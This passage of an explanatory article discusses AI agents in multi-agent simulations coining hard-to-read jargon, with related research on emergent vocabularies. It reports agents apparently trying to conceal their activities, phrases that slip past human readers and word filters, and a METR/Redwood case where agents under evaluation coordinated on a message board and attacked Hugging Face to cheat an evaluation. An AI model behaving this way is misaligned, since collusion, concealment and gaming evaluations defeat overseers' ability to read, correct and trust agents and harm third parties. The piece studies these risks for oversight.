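SmarterArticles argues that the agents' language was compression, not a cipher, because a reader who learns the new terms can work out the sentences. That is convincing for "three cold hands" but less so for a DeepSeek agent's remark that "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". Demurrage is a charge for holding on to an asset, and to ghost someone is to stop answering them, but a reader who knows both terms still can't tell what the valve is.

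Andrea Baronchelli, who has studied for twenty years how groups arrive at shared words, draws a more careful distinction in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2026): some messages were compressed, others relied on shared metaphors, and others used technical jargon "without a clear referent". The jargon may be unreadable because it means very little. Alice's repeated "to me" may also have meant very little, though the 2026 agents at least left enough context for people to explain many of their phrases.

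Baronchelli also writes that nobody has shown that the agents invented an entirely new language or deliberately hid their conversations. The Bloomberg-based report on 华尔街见闻 does mention that agents tried to conceal their activities, but it lists this separately from the hard-to-read language and does not say they used the language to conceal them.

"Dialect" is a better word than "language" for what the agents developed, since they kept English grammar and most of its vocabulary. But the Chinese word for dialect, 方言, covers regional varieties such as Cantonese, which Mandarin speakers often can't follow at all. "Jargon" would have been more accurate and would probably have attracted fewer readers.

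### How a group of agents gets its own words

The 2017 bots drifted away from English because training kept changing them. In Emergence World, nobody told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for doing so. An agent used a phrase, others read and repeated it, and soon they no longer explained it. The agents could keep using these phrases because they remembered earlier exchanges.

Researchers had good reason to expect this. In a model that Baronchelli and colleagues published in 2006, simple agents met in pairs, proposed names for things and learned from each meeting. The agents could settle on one of several competing names without a leader and without any of them seeing the whole group. Baronchelli and Damon Centola found the same with people in 2015. They paired participants to name a face and rewarded them for choosing the same name. When anyone could be paired with anyone,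 one name eventually took over. In later work, language models also developed shared conventions.

A separate study, *GlossoGen* (2026), gave agents a cooperative task in which every character they wrote used up one second of a limited time budget. The researchers set the budget at either 2,000 or 150 seconds, and either included or left out a "postmortem" stage. They ran each combination ten times with each of three models from OpenAI and Anthropic, for a total of 120 runs of 15 rounds each.

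To see how far the agents' messages had moved from English, the researchers measured perplexity, as FAIR had, but used GPT-2, an old language model trained on English text, to predict the messages. Some messages went well beyond abbreviation and formed a systematic code. The researchers argue that even most humans would struggle to decode the messages from successful runs without a lot of time and context.

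This is stronger evidence of a hard-to-read code than anything about Bob and Alice, because the researchers report finding a system in the messages, not just success at the task. Elias Stengel-Eskin of the University of Texas at Austin and Simon Kirby of the University of Edinburgh led the project. Its funder, Schmidt Sciences, announced it in *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) on 14 September, the day before the first newspaper reports about Emergence. The two studies are easy to confuse, but only Emergence's had a simulated society.

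A Belgian study that reached the Chinese press in October shows that a machine vocabulary can also be readable. 张 (2026) covered it for the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* in *AI智能体可自发形成一套词汇体系* ("AI agents can spontaneously form a vocabulary"). Researchers at the Free University of Brussels and the University of Namur gave their agents no words. The agents made up words, attached them to concepts, and adjusted both according to whether each exchange succeeded. They interacted in pairs, and shared rules gradually spread through the whole group.

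The method worked on 37 datasets, including the chemistry of wines, NASA's data on planets outside the solar system, and pictures of birds and faces. It was meant for practical uses such as robots and self-driving cars, whose sensors detect things that human languages have few words for. Even two sensors of the same type may give different readings.

Each word in the resulting language corresponds to a typical example of a concept, and people can trace that example back to the sensor data. According to the newspaper, the language was not 黑话, a secret jargon that humans can't understand. The Belgian agents' language was much more foreign than the one in Emergence World, since it did not start from English, but people could analyse it more systematically. An editor's note in the newspaper still gave a measured warning that humans should keep machine languages understandable and make sure they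 can step in and correct them. The note appeared on the same portal as the "dialect" items.

### Why it matters more than in 2017

Unlike Bob and Alice, the agents in Emergence World could browse the web and run code, and companies now give similar agents access to their own systems. People who supervise such agents rely heavily on reading what the agents write. Satya Nitta, a co-founder of Emergence, warns that "observability is not the same thing as understandability", meaning that even a complete record of the messages is of limited use to someone who can't understand them.

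The agents used "three cold hands", for example, to tell each other that a document had passed three independent checks. A supervisor would want to know that, but anyone who took the phrase for nonsense would have no reason to ask whether the checks had happened. An automatic filter for suspicious words would also miss a word that the agents had coined the day before.

The problem is also harder to fix at the source. FAIR could change how it trained two small programs and test the result. In Emergence World, the new vocabulary arose among agents running on finished models and spread through their messages. A company that tested one of these models alone before releasing it would not have found "cold hands". Baronchelli adds that his experiments with language models produced group biases that no individual agent had, and that changing the size of a group could reverse a preference.

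In the most serious case he describes, agents being evaluated by OpenAI found a shared message board and used it to coordinate, according to an August 2026 investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood. The case did not involve an unreadable language. Words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP began to affect what agents did, and some agents started signing their messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation. Among other projects, they organised an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, hoping to cheat on an evaluation. Some agents recognised that this was wrong but joined in anyway because it seemed useful to the group.

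The agents wrote in plain English, and anyone can read "STOP", but that did not prevent the attack. It probably did help investigators work out afterwards what the agents had been doing and what they had known. This would have been much harder if the agents had written like those in the Gemini world.
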